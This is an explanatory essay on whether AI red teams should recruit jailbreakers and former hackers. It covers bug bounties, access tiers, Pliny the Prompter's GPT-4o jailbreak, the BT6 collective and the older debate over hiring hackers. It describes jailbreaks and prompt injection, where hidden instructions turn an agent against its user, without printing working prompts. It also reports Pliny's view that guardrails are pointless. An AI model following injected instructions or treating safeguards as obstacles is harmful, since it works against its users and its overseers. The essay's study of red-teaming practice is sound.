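# Should AI red teams recruit people skilled at breaking the systems they test?

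## Red teaming, jailbreaks and the people who might be recruited

An AI red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks an AI system at its owner's request so that the owner can fix the weaknesses they find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military of the 1960s, when a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security later adopted both terms, with the red team playing the intruder and the blue team defending. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation.

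Hardly anyone in the field objects to outsiders attacking a model before its release. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, which Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that leading laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But some of the people who are best at this learned it by breaking models, or computers, without permission, and opinions differ on whether a company or a government institute should recruit them. Part of the disagreement comes from imprecise language, because these people fall into at least three groups and "recruit" can mean anything from paying a prize to hiring someone as staff.

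### How an exercise runs

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage red teaming. The paper describes four linked steps: the team hypothesises a risk, designs a way to test for it, attacks the system and identifies the resulting harms, and proposes a repair.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that discusses a forthcoming detective novel and must never reveal the murderer. The red team first defines the harm as any reply that would let a reader identify the murderer. It then decides who will attack, for how long, and whether they will use the public chat window or a programming interface. Ten testers each hold twenty conversations in which they try to extract the name. A grader who took no part in the attack reads all 200 transcripts and marks six as leaks. The publisher's engineers then retrain the chatbot or add a filter that blocks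 replies containing the name, and the testers repeat the six successful conversations and try some new ones. They also ask ordinary questions to check that the chatbot still discusses the book, since refusing to discuss it at all would prevent leaks but make the chatbot useless.

The choice of harm and the wording of the brief affect red-teaming results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the attacker's instructions changed. Instructions that named a broad domain of harm or one very specific harm produced more successful attacks than those in between. Examples in the brief were associated with higher success, and explicit definitions of harm with lower success. The attackers were language models working from briefs originally written for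 people, so the size of the effect on human testers is an open question. Still, a fair comparison between a star recruit's score and a staff member's requires both to have worked from the same brief.

The last step, repair, often goes badly for reasons unrelated to the testers' skill. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when fixing a serious flaw is expensive. One tester recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the blue team win. Recruiting more skilled attackers would not help an employer like that.

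### The terms

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. These are mainly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. For example, any message that gets the publisher's chatbot to reveal the murderer's name is a jailbreak.

A universal jailbreak works on nearly all forbidden questions in a domain. At the publisher, it would be a single technique that revealed the ending of every book on the list. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* contrasts it with a narrow jailbreak, which depends on the particulars of one question or context. Developers need a firmer test to decide who gets paid. Anthropic's 2024 announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, defines a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a defined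 number of specific harmful questions. Developers focus most on this kind because a person planning serious harm would need answers to many questions, and a trick that works once would be of little use.

Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are systems that act for a user by reading mail, browsing or making purchases. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user. This makes the user the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Someone who is good at jailbreaks may not be good at prompt injection, or the reverse.

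The usual measure of an attacker, or of a defence, is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempts

For the detective novel, that is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants held 271,588 chats with AI agents, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and scored 8,648 successes. The success rate is 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission. Both rates are correct, but the second is higher because participants saw how the agent had responded before they decided whether to submit.

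A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report rather than for their time, so a participant who finds none may earn nothing.

An unguarded model is a version without its refusal training or filters. Developers sometimes give one to testers to learn what the model could do for an attacker who had already beaten every safeguard. Access to such a model matters so much because anyone who has it can get forbidden answers without any skill at jailbreaking.

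### Who does the work now

In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found three types of team. Five of the exercises tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth took place at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some teams consisted of handpicked experts in fields such as national security, medicine or law. Others were crowds drawn from online piecework platforms or from the audience of a live event. In the third type, developers prompted or trained language models to do the attacking in place of people.

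The type of team influenced what it found. Crowds worked under time pressure and could reach the models only through a programming interface. They drifted towards harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts had more time and fewer limits, and a few received models without guardrails.

In the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues, testers still range from lay people and crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security practitioners, and engagements last from thirty minutes to two weeks. Of the 228 works they reviewed, 190 concern automated attacks and only 38 concern manual ones. These publication counts are weak evidence of how companies divide their hours between the two.

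The interviews by Ren and colleagues are more useful for understanding red teaming inside companies, though they cover only 17 people in one country. Five were in-house red teamers, three were engineers who doubled as red teamers, two worked for outsourcing firms, five were university researchers, one was a product manager, and one was an outside expert in risk and crisis management. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been doing the work for under a year. One team had four members, all part-time interns. On another project, six junior red teamers worked against a blue team of seventeen senior engineers.

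Because red teams are not always elite squads, a company that turns down a gifted rule-breaker may give the job to an intern rather than to an equally gifted person with a clean record.

One outsourced tester told Ren and colleagues that his company seeks out aggressive "high-quality users" and places them among its professional red teamers to cause disruption. A university researcher in the same study said that strangers are useful on a team because people who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and become less inventive. Each remark comes from a single interviewee, but they suggest why a red team might want recruits who haven't been taught where the developers think the weak spots are.

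### Three groups that the question runs together

Contest-proven testers are people who have shown their skill in authorised competitions or bounties, such as anyone who scored a success in the prompt-injection contest described above. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers sponsored that contest, which ran on Gray Swan Arena, a public platform for such events. Participants who got an agent to misbehave did what the sponsors had asked, on models entered for that purpose, and broke no rules.

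Independent jailbreakers break public models without authorisation and may publish the result. The best known uses the pseudonym Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 pm, VentureBeat reported, Pliny posted a prompt on X that bypassed the model's guardrails, and anyone could use it until OpenAI patched the vulnerability.

The rule at stake here is part of a contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Both companies reserve the right to suspend or close the accounts of users who break these rules. Breaking a company's terms is less serious than breaking the criminal law, although what a person does with a jailbroken model can be a crime.

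Independent jailbreakers are hard to characterise. In the early days of the hobby, Fortune (2023) found that they included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and academics. Many gathered on a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. Its founder compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game.

Former offenders are people who have committed computer crime or fraud, whether or not a court convicted them. Kevin Mitnick is the standard example from computer security. He broke into the networks of several large companies, pleaded guilty in 1999 to computer and wire fraud, spent about five years in custody, and afterwards ran a consultancy that tested clients' defences. His offences were crimes with victims. People arguing about whether to hire hackers also tend to overlook that skill at entering networks or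 deceiving telephone operators may not carry over to getting past a language model's safeguards. A former offender's value to an AI red team therefore needs separate evidence.

The first two groups differ in authorisation much more than in technique. A prompt that wins a prize in a contest can breach the terms of service when typed into the same model in an ordinary chat. People also move between groups. An independent jailbreaker who does well in a competition becomes a contest-proven tester, but their earlier breaches stay on the record. One of the main disagreements about recruiting is how much those breaches reveal about future conduct.

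### Four ways of taking part

The organiser of a public contest chooses the models and the target behaviours, but the participants mostly select themselves. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has held its prompt-injection contest repeatedly since late 2025 and has added a three-week public bug bounty with large prizes. Recruiting for such contests means advertising them and paying the winners. Participants work through a web page and learn little that a paying customer couldn't. Turning away a talented jailbreaker protects very little, since that person can attack the public model without entering the contest.

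Companies choose who takes part in an invitation-only bounty. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants to its private bounty on biological risks for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires those it accepts to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also takes applications and requires such an agreement. Recruiting someone this way means admitting them to a closed group and paying them for each result. Members see material that the public does not, such as the list of harmful test questions, and in Anthropic's 2024 round they also got access to safeguards it had not yet deployed. For that round, Anthropic invited experienced security researchers and also people with "demonstrated expertise in identifying jailbreaks in language models". An independent jailbreaker could demonstrate that expertise with a portfolio made up entirely of unauthorised work.

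A contractor under a confidentiality agreement is paid for their time. The developer, or an outsourcing firm acting for it, gives the contractor a brief and perhaps a model that is unreleased or without safeguards, and has to trust them with this material for weeks. The contractor's past matters more here because the material is valuable to others and the agreement only gives the developer a remedy after a leak.

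A red teamer recruited as an employee has a login to internal systems and, over months, learns how the defences work and which known vulnerabilities remain unfixed. Employees therefore pose the greatest insider risk, which is the chance that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages.

The risk depends more on a tester's access tier (how much of the system they may see and use) than on their job title. Testers with closer contractual ties to a company usually get more access, but this need not be so. A company could hire a former offender and confine them to the public model, or lend an outside professor a model without guardrails for an afternoon. Most of the expert teams in the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues worked through an ordinary programming interface, and only some had models without guardrails.

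Whether AI red teams should recruit people skilled at breaking the systems they test depends on which group they recruit from, what access tier the recruits get, and who or what would otherwise do the work. A reader could support OpenAI admitting Pliny to a private bounty if the place would otherwise go to a contest winner of similar ability. The same reader could consistently oppose a laboratory giving a model without safeguards to a person with a fraud conviction if the alternative is a biologist with no talent for jailbreaking, four interns, or an automated attacker that runs all night.

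## Three answers: hire them, keep them out, or use them with limited access

Decades before anyone jailbroke a chatbot, computer security professionals argued about whether to employ people who break into systems. Denning (1990), in *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems*, described such people as "learners and explorers who want to help rather than cause damage". But Spafford (1990), in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?*, concluded that breaking in is wrong even when it does no obvious damage and leads to better security.

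The older debate is mostly about former offenders, but the best-known candidates for an AI red team are independent jailbreakers. Not all of its arguments apply equally well to them.

### Hire them

People who would hire rule-breakers reason roughly as follows.

1. Getting past a defence is a rare skill, and people learn it mostly by doing it.
2. The attackers a company fears have this skill and will not keep to the limits of a polite test.
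3. A red team without it will therefore miss flaws that those attackers find.
4. Some people with the skill have broken rules or laws, and some of these would make trustworthy colleagues.
5. So an employer should judge each candidate individually and hire those who pass, instead of excluding the whole group.

Kevin Mitnick defended the first premise at the 2003 RSA Conference, on a panel about hiring reformed hackers. According to DevX, he asked whether he would want a pilot with 1,000 hours on a flight simulator or 1,000 hours in the air. Chris Wysopal, a member of the hacker group L0pht who became a security company's chief technology officer, was more careful in SC Media's *A Black and White Issue?* (2016). He said people can learn to attack in a laboratory, but some of the most skilled had practised on live networks "with or without permission of the network owner". In Raconteur's *Should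 businesses be employing former hackers?*, David Warburton of F5 Networks compared the choice to hiring a builder. He said people who design defences know best practice but often lack first-hand experience of how an intruder scouts a network and chains attacks together.

Pliny the Prompter gave VentureBeat a similar account of jailbreaking in 2024. Pliny, who had started jailbreaking only about nine months earlier, attributed the skill to "Creativity, pattern-watching, and practice". In *Jailbreaking AGI*, a 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Pliny called writing jailbreaks "99% intuition" and said that technical knowledge helps a little. If so, people won't get the skill from a degree, and employers won't be able to identify it from a CV.

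But someone who can learn this by practising for nine months could also learn it with permission. Mitnick's contrast between the simulator and the aircraft is weaker for language models, because people in authorised contests often attack the same model they would attack without permission.

Simon Khalaf, then chief executive of Vernier Networks, argued for the second premise in a printed debate with a rival executive, writing that "to beat a hacker you have to think like one" (Khalaf and Krishnamurthy, *Should information security firms appoint former hackers to development roles?*). Ben Sadeghipour of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, told Raconteur that hackers with a criminal background can often show how a malicious person would really use a flaw, though their "baggage" can make them hard to work with. An AI red team might benefit most from this knowledge when choosing which harms to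 test. A former fraudster, for example, may know which parts of a scam take the most labour, and so what a criminal would most want a model to do.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, argued in *Hiring Hackers* (2010) against excluding people with computer crime convictions as a class. He said that whether an employer should give such a person a position of trust on its network depends on the crime, the ethics involved, how often that type of criminal reoffends and, above all, the individual. He thought nobody should let Bernie Madoff manage another investment fund, but that a bank might sensibly consult a convicted robber about its security. Schneier distinguished thinking like an attacker, which the defenders of complex systems often need to do, from acting like a criminal. He also considered a conviction a poor guide to character, because computer crimes vary widely,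 many early convictions were unjust, and people change after their teens.

Schneier admitted that a rule such as "we don't hire felons" makes an employer less likely to hire the wrong person. He called it coarse, much like hiring only people with a particular certificate, and said that employers who rely on checkboxes won't get the best people. He also conceded that employers don't always have time to look more closely. His argument therefore supports reading an application from someone with a criminal record, but not preferring that applicant. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that if the reoffending rate for a type of crime matters, the decision can't rest wholly on the individual.

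Other supporters worry about the people employers turn away. In another printed debate, *If the good guys don't hire the "unhireable," the bad guys will*, with Schmidt, Winn Schwartau complained that screening excludes applicants who have debts, lack a degree or use cannabis, and loses the talents of people on the autism spectrum. Most of the people he describes have harmed nobody, so his argument supports looser screening more than it supports hiring former offenders. In *Is hiring a hacker ever a good idea?* (2018), Nicole van der Meulen, an analyst at Europol, said that never hiring offenders amounts to "a life sentence". Sam Curry, chief security officer at Cybereason, told Raconteur that he had kept such people out of his companies for years, but had since changed his mind and counted former adversaries among his best colleagues.

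### What Pliny and BT6 believe

Pliny leads BT6, a collective of AI hackers that sells testing to AI developers, other companies and governments. Its website, *Frontier AI Red Team*, lists 27 active operators and more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities, and calls the group's members "Guardrail arsonists".

Pliny told Latent Space that "liberating" models is the point of the work. Pliny believes that people and AI models will grow together, so restrictions on a model also restrict its user's mind. This is why Pliny sees jailbreaking as a matter of free speech and free information.

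Pliny also argues that guardrails don't work. The number of ways to address a model keeps growing, so developers who try to block them one at a time will always be behind. Each added layer of training or filtering makes the model somewhat less capable and creative. An experienced attacker who meets a well-guarded model will switch to another. Pliny concludes that real-world safety depends on how quickly people can explore what models do, and has little to do with locking models down. By this reasoning, publishing jailbreaks is a public service, and Pliny told VentureBeat, "In a way we're helping do their job for them".

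A developer who took all this seriously might hesitate to hire Pliny, because if guardrails are futile, finding holes in them does little to improve them. Pliny told Latent Space that BT6 tries to avoid contracts that involve the "lobotomization" of models, Pliny's word for training that restricts them. The collective prefers to look for flaws that might, for example, let an AI agent leak someone's credit card details, and it recommends fixing the surrounding system before retraining the model. But its website offers to test whether a model reveals dangerous chemical or biological information, so BT6 seems willing to work on at least some of the harms that guardrails are meant to prevent.

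Secrecy is another obstacle. Pliny was about halfway through Anthropic's eight-level public jailbreaking challenge when the web page malfunctioned and accepted an old answer for every remaining level. Anthropic fixed the fault, and Pliny had to start again. Pliny asked whether the company would publish the attacks it was collecting from volunteers. Anthropic added a cash bounty instead, and Pliny declined to compete for it.

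Latent Space's notes on the podcast episode summarize BT6's ethos as "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested". John V, who appeared with Pliny, was more flexible. He said BT6 accepts a secrecy clause when a client insists on one and refusing would mean missing the newest technology. "We're open source up until we can't be," he said. BT6's website promises clients "Total discretion". Based on these statements, a client could expect BT6 to sign a confidentiality agreement, but not to agree with the secrecy.

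### Keep them out

Opponents of hiring argue that the employer loses more than it gains, and that the hire would be wrong even if the employer benefited. The first argument has three premises.

1. Breaking a system and securing it take different skills, so a history of attacks is weak evidence that someone will be useful.
2. A person who has broken into systems before is more likely than others to abuse an employer's trust.
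3. Employers can find equally able people with clean records.

It follows that the rule-breaker brings extra risk and no extra benefit, and that the employer should choose someone else.

The security analyst Kurt Seifried argued for the first premise in an article that shares Schneier's title, *Hiring Hackers* (2000). He said that most hackers download tools other people wrote, and he doubted that convicted hackers were very good, since they had been caught. Even a brilliant recruit who closed every hole in a network would not make it secure, he argued, because new problems appear and security requires continual assessment, planning, implementation and review. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, made a similar point in *What did you really expect?* (2007), a post for CERIAS, the university's security research centre. He wrote that so many systems are weak, and so many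 attack tools are available, that breaking in doesn't prove much skill. Ira Winkler, Hewlett-Packard's chief security strategist, told Mitnick's panel that protecting a computer is the hard part, according to CRN's *Hiring Of Hackers Draws Heated Debate*.

These points count more against hiring someone to run a company's defences than against hiring a red teamer, whose main job is to break things. A red team does propose repairs, but engineers usually make them. Seifried's doubt about borrowed tools is also easier to resolve with jailbreakers. When Pliny posted a new jailbreak within hours of GPT-4o's release, anyone could check that it worked. The doubt still applies to people who paste in other people's prompts.

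Seifried raised the question of trust with a maxim from lawyers, "never put a perjurer on the stand". A network administrator can read other people's mail and leave a hidden way back into the system with hardly a trace, so he thought it foolish to give that power to someone who had already abused a computer. Spafford accepted in the CERIAS post that offenders can reform, but he wrote that some relapse and that a job with access to valuable things is "almost certainly too much temptation" for some of them. Christopher Painter, a prosecutor on the 2003 panel, worried more about attitude. He said hackers had shown disregard for other people's rights and habitually told themselves that what they did was not so bad.

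The argument from past conduct is weaker against independent jailbreakers, who may never have held a position of trust that they could abuse. Painter's point about attitude applies to them more easily, since Pliny openly regards the rules as pointless and told VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something". That attitude probably helps with jailbreaking, but a manager would be right to wonder whether someone who holds it would honor a confidentiality agreement.

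The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If two candidates are equally good, even a tiny difference in risk should decide between them, and the employer doesn't need evidence that former offenders often betray employers. But if the rule-breaker is better, the employer has to weigh the extra skill against the extra risk. Winkler was confident that equally good candidates could be found. He said that if he were shown someone with a criminal record and a set of skills, he could find "30 people with the same skill set", if not a better one, and no record.

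Khalaf's opponent, Sathvik Krishnamurthy of Voltage Security, thought someone with a PhD from a top computer science department was always a better choice than a hacker, because they would understand the underlying science and have high ethical standards. IT Pro's *Would you employ a hacker or malware writer?* similarly argues that security companies can teach clever programmers who have never broken the law to think like attackers.

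Neither Winkler nor Krishnamurthy had jailbreaking in mind. Pliny attributes skill at jailbreaking almost entirely to intuition, so a doctorate in computer science may be poor preparation for it. Testers who have done well in contests are more plausible candidates for Winkler's thirty. But the premise has to hold for the very best jailbreakers, since nobody proposes taking a risk on a mediocre one, and there may be fewer than thirty people at that level.

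A hire can also be hard to defend afterwards. Krishnamurthy warned that a large customer might drop a supplier on discovering that its lead developer was a hacker, and Seifried raised the possibility of shareholder lawsuits. Marcus Ranum, an early firewall designer, shared the worry. He wrote the opposing half of Schneier's 2010 debate, but the two men disagreed less about individual hires than that format suggests. In a passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's essay, Ranum also began with "it depends", but leaned towards "no" because "it's harder to explain what happened if something goes wrong".

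Ranum's deeper objection was moral, and it applied even to a brilliant recruit who never misbehaved again. In his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, he compared paying hackers to test systems with scattering breadcrumbs under a stove to get rid of cockroaches. He saw hacking as a social problem that required a change of attitudes, and in Ranum (2000), *The Network Police Blotter*, he welcomed companies' announcements that "we don't hire hackers". When a correspondent insisted that hacking was cool, he replied in *Hacking's American as Apple Cider* (2005) that it did society more harm than good.

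The argument is that if notorious hackers get good jobs, other people will copy them, and most of the victims will have no connection to the company that benefits from hiring the hackers. Spafford agreed in the CERIAS post that stories of hackers being hired may tempt people to commit crimes as a shortcut to fame and riches. He added that hiring criminals treats honest experts as fools.

A reader of Schneier's essay drew the opposite conclusion from similar reasoning. The reader argued that if no company hires offenders, they will go back to crime and every company will suffer, although each would prefer that another company took the risk.

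In his 1990 paper, Spafford applied a stricter principle, judging an act by whether it would be acceptable if everyone did it rather than by its results, which nobody can fully predict. He argued that nobody may set fire to a shopping centre to draw attention to a fire hazard. He also rejected intruders' defence that they were learning, which he compared to claiming that joyriding in stolen cars teaches mechanical engineering.

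Part of Spafford's argument doesn't apply well to jailbreaking. He stressed that the owner has to check the entire system after a break-in, because an intruder who says "just looking" may be lying. Jailbreaking a chatbot through the ordinary chat window doesn't raise doubts about other people's files. Publishing the jailbreak is closer to what he condemned. He objected to releasing details of attacks when some sites can't install the fix, and Ranum likened releasing an attack program to handing out loaded submachine guns.

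Ranum also doubted that this kind of testing was worth much, whoever did it. He called the cycle of finding a hole, fixing it and looking for the next one "Penetrate and Patch". If it worked, he wrote, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs by then. He wanted software that was secure by design, and thought that professionals who taught themselves to hack were learning techniques that would soon be obsolete. Pliny also thinks that blocking attacks one at a time is hopeless, and wants repairs to the system around the model. If they are right, jailbreakers are less useful to a company that intends only to patch the holes they find. The arguments are weaker when a tester's success persuades the company to redesign a system or delay a release.

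### Use them with limited access

In SC Media's article, Katie Moussouris, who has set up bug bounties for Microsoft and other large organisations, said a bounty gives an organisation the benefit of a hacker's experience "without having to hire hackers on". This suits employers that dislike risk or cannot hire people with convictions. In the spring of 2016 the US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bug bounty, "Hack the Pentagon", through HackerOne, where Moussouris was chief policy officer. Phyllis Schneck, a senior Homeland Security official, told the same magazine that federal systems were too sensitive for experts with criminal backgrounds and that her department wanted "integrity, not a criminal mindset". The two positions are compatible because an organisation can pay someone for reporting a flaw without giving them a job inside the system.

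The argument rests on separating two things that a job offer bundles together. The employer wants the findings, and the danger comes from the access. If the company can buy the findings while withholding most of the access, it no longer has to decide whether it trusts the finder. A simple sum shows what is at stake:

net gain = extra value of the findings − (extra chance of betrayal × damage the access permits)

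Whether a developer should hire an independent jailbreaker can depend on how much access the job gives. In an invented example, a developer expects the jailbreaker to find flaws worth $200,000 more than those the next-best candidate would find, but thinks the jailbreaker is 2 percentage points more likely to leak what they see. If the job comes with an unguarded model and internal systems, and a leak would cost $50 million, the extra expected loss is $1 million and the developer should not hire them. If the jailbreaker sees only the public model and a list of test questions, and a leak would cost $500,000, the extra expected loss is $10,000 and the developer should hire them.

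Others in the security debate had a similar idea. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust told SC Media that a company should first imagine its most sensitive data becoming public. A leak of credit card details would be embarrassing but survivable, whereas a leak of military secrets could put the company out of business. Wysopal said that organisations that hire former criminals often make them trainers or advisers and keep them away from live networks. One of Schneier's readers would "in a heartbeat" have had Mitnick lecture staff on how con artists trick employees, but would not have given him access to the network.

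AI developers can also pay for attacks through public contests. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest, offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

The main objection to limited access is that it may also limit what the tester finds. John V told Latent Space that everything a developer attaches to a model widens the area open to attack. A tester who has only a chat window can't discover what happens when the model has somebody's email account, a browser and the company's internal tools. The worst flaws may lie in the connections between these parts, and a person may need weeks inside the system to find them. In the invented example, the case for limited access assumed that the findings would still be worth an extra $200,000. If restricting the jailbreaker cut that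 figure below $10,000, the developer would be worse off.

Vetting can also exclude the people the scheme is meant to attract. Invitation-only bounties such as OpenAI's require participants to give their names and promise secrecy, but Pliny works under a pseudonym, disguised his voice on the Latent Space podcast and turned down Anthropic's bounty on principle. A developer could end up approving pleasant, competent people while the most skilled attacker stays outside. Dropping the vetting would let that person in, but the developer could then safely show participants only what it would show the public.

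Supporters of limited access can reply that the limits can be loosened over time. Naaman Hart, a security architect at Digital Guardian, told Raconteur that controls make sense at first, as long as the recruit gets regular chances to earn trust. An independent jailbreaker might begin with the public model, move to unreleased safeguards after several honest reports, and later join the staff. At that point the policy is a slower way of hiring. It also works only if people who behave well with little access keep doing so with more, when the temptation is much greater.

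Limited access doesn't resolve Ranum's moral complaint. A prize or a consultant's fee rewards a notorious hacker much as a salary does, and Ranum explicitly included fees for penetration tests among the rewards he objected to. Someone who opposes hiring only because of the risk can accept a bounty, but anyone who thinks it wrong to reward the offence should also object to paying bounties to known rule-breakers.

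### Where the three answers part

Several of the disagreements are about facts.

- How much more do the best rule-breakers find than the best available people with clean records? Mitnick's pilot and Winkler's thirty candidates imply opposite answers. A fair test would give both groups the same models, time and instructions.
- Could automated attackers find the same flaws? If so, a company can turn down both kinds of candidate at little cost, and the size of Winkler's pool hardly matters.
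- How much more often do people with a record of attacks betray an employer than colleagues in similar jobs without one? The answer may differ between a person with a fraud conviction and one who has only broken a chatbot's terms of service.
- Does recruiting independent jailbreakers change what they do with their findings? If they would publish anyway, the company gains less from paying them. If payment persuades them to report privately first, it gains more than the flaws themselves.
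- How much of a skilled tester's value survives restricted access? The case for bounties and contests needs the answer to be "most of it", at least for the flaws that matter most.
- Does paying known rule-breakers produce more imitators than it draws away from crime? Ranum and Schneier's reader make opposite predictions, and both could be right about different groups.

The remaining disagreements are moral, and no count of flaws or leaks will settle them.

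- Does a rule-breaker's usefulness to a red team count in favour of hiring them if they gained the skill by doing wrong? Spafford's principle rules out usefulness as a defence of the original act, but someone could accept that and still think it permissible to hire the person afterwards.
- What does an employer owe to an applicant who kept the rules and is slightly less skilled? Spafford thinks that passing over honest experts insults them, while van der Meulen thinks that permanent exclusion punishes offenders beyond their sentence.
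- How serious is it to jailbreak a public model without permission? A person who regards it as a minor breach of contract will see little to forgive, and one who regards publishing the result as handing out weapons will see a great deal.

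## What security and fraud prevention gained from hiring former attackers

Security companies have hired hackers since at least the 1990s, but there is little good evidence on whether former offenders do the job better than other specialists. The bug bounty studies described below cover thousands of reports, but none separates participants by criminal record. Most of the other evidence comes from accounts of individual careers, often told by the people themselves.

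This evidence suggests that companies gain from outside hackers, who find flaws that staff miss. It does not show that hackers must have broken the law to find those flaws.

### The L0pht and @stake

According to *Keep Your Enemies Closer*, a book chapter on hiring hackers, most security professionals oppose the practice, and its most notable example is @stake. This security consultancy merged with the L0pht, a Boston hacker group, in January 2000. But @stake is a poor example of hiring criminals, because Poulsen (2000), in *@Stake jilts Phiber Optik*, reported no known computer crime by any member of the L0pht. The group published flaws in commercial software and sold a program for testing passwords. Nearly all its members had held ordinary day jobs, and four had worked at the research laboratory BBN Technologies.

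The L0pht influenced the software industry. It released its password tester, L0phtCrack, in 1997, when software companies often denied that their products had flaws. In an interview for *LOpht in Transition* (Fitzgerald, 2007), Bruce Schneier credited the group's tools with forcing those companies to fix the flaws. Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, applauded companies for refusing to hire hackers. Nevertheless, while running a company that made intrusion-detection software, he paid the L0pht to review its code and write parts of the product. He told Fitzgerald that the members were "great guys", but he blamed them for changing the industry for the worse, because their success drew in imitators who looked for flaws almost as a way to blackmail companies.

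All of this happened before the merger, so it is weak evidence of what @stake gained from hiring the L0pht's members. Their recollections in Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025) are mixed. Joe Grand, a hardware specialist, said the company gave them a funded laboratory but never worked out how to make money from the research. A new chief executive fired the member known as Space Rogue. Others left or lost their jobs, and by 2007 only one still worked for Symantec, which had bought @stake in 2004. @stake also employed respected specialists from outside the L0pht, including Dan Geer and Window Snyder, so it is hard to say whose work produced its results.

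Two of the members, Chris Wysopal and Christien Rioux, later founded Veracode, which automatically scans software for flaws. By 2007 the company had raised $19.5 million, and Rioux had patented part of its method. Veracode's scanner is probably the most solid thing to come out of the group after the merger, and it is a defensive product.

One story from the oral history shows both the group's skill and a reason to be wary of it. Before the @stake deal, the L0pht was negotiating to join Cambridge Technology Partners and offered to test the firm's security. The firm signed an agreement allowing the test. The hackers got into the executives' voicemail and heard how much the firm was privately willing to pay. Peiter Zatko, the group's best-known member, recalled that they then held out for more. The executives realised what had happened within five minutes of the final briefing and never spoke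 to the group again. A criminal record check would not have warned the firm, because the members had no known crimes.

@stake did check criminal records. In 2000 it offered a job to Mark Abene, known as Phiber Optik, who had served ten months in prison after a hacking conviction in 1993, but it withdrew the offer after a late background check. Ernst & Young had earlier hired Abene after his release, according to Fortune (2015). By the time @stake rejected him, he was running a three-person consultancy, and he told Poulsen that most of its work came through recommendations. If his account is accurate, his clients were presumably satisfied.

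Poulsen also found that employers had reasons unrelated to skill or honesty for avoiding convicted applicants. Chris Goggans, a former hacker who had never faced prosecution, was by then a director at a security firm. He said he wouldn't hire anyone with a felony conviction, because it could affect the firm's insurance, its bonding and the employee's chances of getting a defence clearance.

### Kevin Mitnick and Mustafa Al-Bassam

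Mitnick's crimes are better documented than the results of his consulting. According to IT Brew's *Kevin Mitnick, the hacker turned security consultant, is dead at 59* (2023), he gained access to as many as 20,000 credit card numbers and hacked government and university networks. After his release, the terms of his supervision barred him from using computers, mobile phones or anything else that connected to the internet.

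The most flattering account of Mitnick's second career is *Kevin David Mitnick (Aug 6, 1963 - July 16, 2023)*, a tribute from KnowBe4, a security training company in which he was a partner. It says he had been a successful consultant since 2000, testing the defences of the world's largest companies and teaching dozens of companies and government agencies about social engineering (tricking people into giving an attacker access). He can't have done much hands-on testing while the ban lasted.

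Mitnick built a long career selling his advice, but companies keep the results of security tests confidential, so outsiders can't compare what he found with what a competitor would have found for the same fee. Some customers may also have been paying for his fame. Employees who would skip an ordinary security course might turn up to hear a man the FBI had hunted. Their employer could reasonably count that as a benefit, but it wouldn't show that he was better than other testers at finding flaws.

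There is even less evidence about the hiring of Mustafa Al-Bassam. In 2011, when he was 16, he helped the hacking group LulzSec break into the servers of the security firm HBGary Federal and leak 70,000 private emails. Police arrested him, and he was banned from the internet for two years. In March 2016 the British payments company Secure Trading appointed him as a security adviser and was criticized for it, SC Media reported. The magazine didn't describe what he did in the job. He later earned a doctorate in computer science and co-founded a blockchain company, so he was evidently able, but whether Secure Trading became any safer is unknown.

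### Frank Abagnale, Brett Johnson and Sam Antar

Former fraudsters have advised banks, police forces and the public for decades. The most famous is Frank Abagnale, the subject of the 2002 film *Catch Me If You Can*. By his own account, he spent his late teens posing as an airline pilot, a doctor and a lawyer while cashing millions of dollars in bad cheques. In *The Greatest Hoax on Earth* (2020), Alan Logan used prison and court records to argue that Abagnale was in a New York prison for much of that time and that his real crimes were much smaller. Reporters had raised doubts as early as 1978.

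Abagnale became a successful lecturer on cheque fraud and identity theft, and his audiences included banks and law enforcement agencies. His clients chose him partly for a criminal career that seems to have been largely invented, though some of his advice may still have been good. Employers who hire someone for their past crimes should verify that person's account of them.

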